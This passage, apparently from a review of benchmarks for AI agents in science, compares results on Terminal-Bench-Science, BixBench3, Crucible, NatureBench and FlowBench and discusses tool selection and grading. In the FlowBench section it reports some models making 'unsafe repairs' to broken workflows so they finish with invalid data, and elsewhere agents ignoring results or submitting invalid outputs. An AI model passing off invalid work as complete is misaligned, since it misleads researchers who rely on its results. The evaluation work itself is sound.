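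The choice between these designs made little difference. Success depended much more on how well the tools fit the task, and a sophisticated design couldn't make up for poor tools or missing knowledge. When a model already knew enough about the field, the agent framework could add work without improving the result. The study suggests that designing the tools for a successful agent may take as much expertise as developers had hoped the agent would replace.

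The measure of fit is the similarity between embeddings, so it depends on how the tools and tasks are worded. The CIF-to-SMILES converter would seem a poor fit for the crystal question by that measure, although the chain can't work without it. The result supports giving agents relevant tools, but embedding similarity isn't a reliable way to choose them.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger successor, with more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in the same two agent designs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. The language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The field and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%,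 and the agent's design for only 1.5%.

These shares depend on what the researchers chose to vary. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ greatly in ability, while both agent designs are simple loops. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence about agents with a dependency graph, a separate planner or automatic checks.

In another experiment, agents received the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including its tool calls and their results. In the machine-learning tasks, agents scored higher than usual after receiving just one or two of these steps. In spectroscopy, chemical analysis and synthesis planning, they improved only when they received nearly the whole run. A good first choice of tool may solve much of a routine problem, but investigative work requires new decisions as the evidence comes in.

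Ríos-García and colleagues also found that in 68% of runs, an agent obtained a result and then ignored it. The rate was highest (82%) in routine workflows, where the leading agents scored close to perfectly on the easier tasks, so ignoring a result doesn't always lower scores. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that every tool call contributed to it. The exact percentages are less certain because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, labelled the steps.

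### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science takes its tasks from researchers' own work. Reviewers accepted 70 of 920 proposals for the first release, in August 2026. Of these tasks, 19 are in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, nine in engineering and eight in the Earth sciences. In one, the agent must use satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain. In another, it must measure how far immune cells have entered melanoma tumors.

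The agents work in a command-line environment, where they can run software and write programs. Task-specific tests check the files the agents produce. The scores therefore reflect the agents' choice of methods and software, but don't measure how well they select tools from a list of descriptions.

Each model attempted every task three times. The best score at release was 30.0%, and Snorkel AI's later leaderboard shows how quickly it rose:

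| Model | Release date in 2026 | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 68.1% | $4,997 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 63.3% | $4,874 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 40.0% | $6,250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.0% | $6,990 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 22.4% | $4,220 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 21.4% | $14,180 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 10 | 15.7% | $386 |

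GPT-6 Astra, released less than six weeks after Claude Opus 5, more than doubled the best score and cost less than a third as much per completed task. The leaderboard covers models released up to late September, so newer models may do better.

Part of the increase may come from how the reviewers chose the tasks. Terminal-Bench reports that they used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to find problems that the best models couldn't easily solve. Those two models' scores are therefore low partly by design, while later models had no influence on the selection. Because the reviewers selected difficult tasks, 68.1% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would succeed at ordinary research tasks.

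Astra's scores range from 58.8% in the physical sciences and 59.6% in the life sciences to 80.4% in mathematics. These differences are uncertain because each field has only 8 to 19 tasks. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is also uncertain. The leaderboard gives an error of ±3.2 points for Astra, which matches the standard error for 210 independent runs. But three runs of one task are likely to have similar outcomes, so the true error is probably larger.

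### Reproducing published studies

Some tests involve even longer tasks. In BixBench3, from the research company Edison Scientific, each of the 20 tasks comes from a published paper in computational biology. The agent receives the raw data, a research objective and a general plan of the method. It must build the analysis and produce results such as a table of protein levels. A program then compares these results with those of the original study. Attempts took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and the largest ran for 24 hours and cost $525.

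The first 13 models scored between 0 and 0.48 out of 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest. Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 0.523, according to Edison Scientific's leaderboard. Because the task already includes a plan, a low score may reflect problems carrying out the analysis more than problems choosing the overall method.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* tested agents without such a plan. They had to reach the scientific conclusions of 21 single-cell analyses from raw or nearly raw data, and the best systems passed 16 of 63 runs (25.4%). The two tests use different data and grading, so the lower score can't be attributed to the missing plan. BixBench3 gives partial credit for a study, while LatchBio counts each run as a pass or a failure.

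*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more of the research process with 1,078 shorter chemistry tasks. The tasks include designing molecules, planning reactions, simulating them and identifying the products. The agents have 75 specialized tools across seven MCP servers, and programs check whether the results are chemically valid.

GLM-5.3 scored highest of the 14 models tested on *Crucible*, with 0.545 out of 1. The test included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's or Google's flagship models. The strongest current models would probably score considerably higher, since they do so on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GLM-5.3 completed only 8.1% of the tasks. Among the models tested on *Crucible*, stronger ones gained more from having tools.

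Agents often submitted chemically invalid results after their tools had run successfully. For instance, an agent can choose a suitable quantum-chemistry program but enter the wrong spin state, which describes how the spins of a molecule's electrons combine. The program can still return a plausible energy, even though the agent has run the wrong calculation.

The tasks on improving reaction conditions reward a different skill. An agent can run a limited number of simulated experiments, whose yields come from real published measurements. If *y* is the best yield it finds, *y*ₘₐₓ the best possible yield and *y*ᵣ the best yield that random choices would be expected to find, its score is

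(*y* − *y*ᵣ) / (*y*ₘₐₓ − *y*ᵣ)

with negative values counted as 0. If random choices would find a yield of 80% and the maximum is 95%, an agent that reaches 89% scores 0.6. The model with the best score on these tasks ranked only twelfth overall, so a laboratory that wants to optimize reactions shouldn't choose a model by its overall score.

The low scores for synthesis planning are harder to interpret. An agent succeeds only if one of its ten proposed routes matches the route in a patent. Chemists can often make a molecule in several ways, so an agent can fail even when it proposes a route as good as the one in the patent.

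### Separating tool selection from other causes of failure

Let *G* mean that an agent chose suitable tools. Its success rate is then

*P*(success) = *P*(*G*) × *P*(success | *G*) + *P*(not *G*) × *P*(success | not *G*)

If unsuitable tools never led to a correct result, the last term would be zero and *P*(*G*) would be at least as high as the success rate. GPT-6 Astra's 68.1% success rate would then mean that it chose suitable tools and methods in at least 68.1% of its runs. Selection errors could account for none, some or all of the 31.9% of runs that failed. The minimum is approximate because a poor choice sometimes produces the right answer by luck.

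The August announcement of Terminal-Bench-Science doesn't analyze why runs failed. On the general Terminal-Bench, which tests other kinds of computer work, GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex for a reason that had little to do with choosing tools. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The instructions didn't mention a time limit. On the tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was ahead by 7 points. Those tasks may differ from the rest, so this result doesn't prove that the newer model is better, but it shows how a time limit can affect a ranking. In science, an agent that chooses a slow but accurate simulation could fail for the same reason.

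Choosing the wrong method seems to be a major cause of failure on NatureBench, which compares agents' results with the best published ones. According to a blog post by Daniel Vaughan (2026), 67.8% of runs fell short of the published result, and a wrong choice of method was the main problem in 45.1% of those, or about 31% of all runs. Agents did best when they could turn a problem into a standard machine-learning task, but matched the published result in only about 18% of runs in biomedical modelling and molecular design. "Method" here covers more than tools, since an agent can choose an unsuitable type of model and still build it with suitable software.

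*FlowBench* (Kurjan and Cribbs, 2026) tests selection more directly. Some of its requests name the bioinformatics tools to use, while others describe only the data and the goal. Most of the 23 models scored close to 100% on standard requests that named the tools. All 23 scored between 44% and 57% when they had to choose the tools themselves, even though the most expensive model cost about 792 times as much to run as the cheapest. Researchers who know which tools they want therefore have reason to name them in the request.

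The benchmark also includes broken workflows that no agent can repair, such as one with an empty input file, where the correct response is to stop. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, the developers report that Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in 75% of these cases and never made an unsafe repair. The models o3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs in 50% of them, so the workflow finished but its data were still invalid. A test that checked only whether the workflow finished would count these runs as successes.

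*FlowBench* partly supports Corral's finding about agent design. Opus 4.7 without special bioinformatics software planned as accurately as the strongest closed system. But plans became much more complete when the developers required an explicit list of dependencies and added one check for missing steps. Letting the model retry after a failed validation made plans less complete.

The developers interpret the narrow range of 44% to 57% as a limit that larger models are unlikely to overcome. An incomplete answer key could also explain the range. A plan passes only if it reproduces an entire toolchain that the developers approved in advance, and every model failed the same group of requests. If the key omits valid toolchains for those requests, even a perfect agent could fail them. In the Galaxy test, agents averaged 87% or more while often using different tools for the same analysis. Running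 the rejected plans and comparing their results with those of the approved plans would show how many of the choices were actually wrong.
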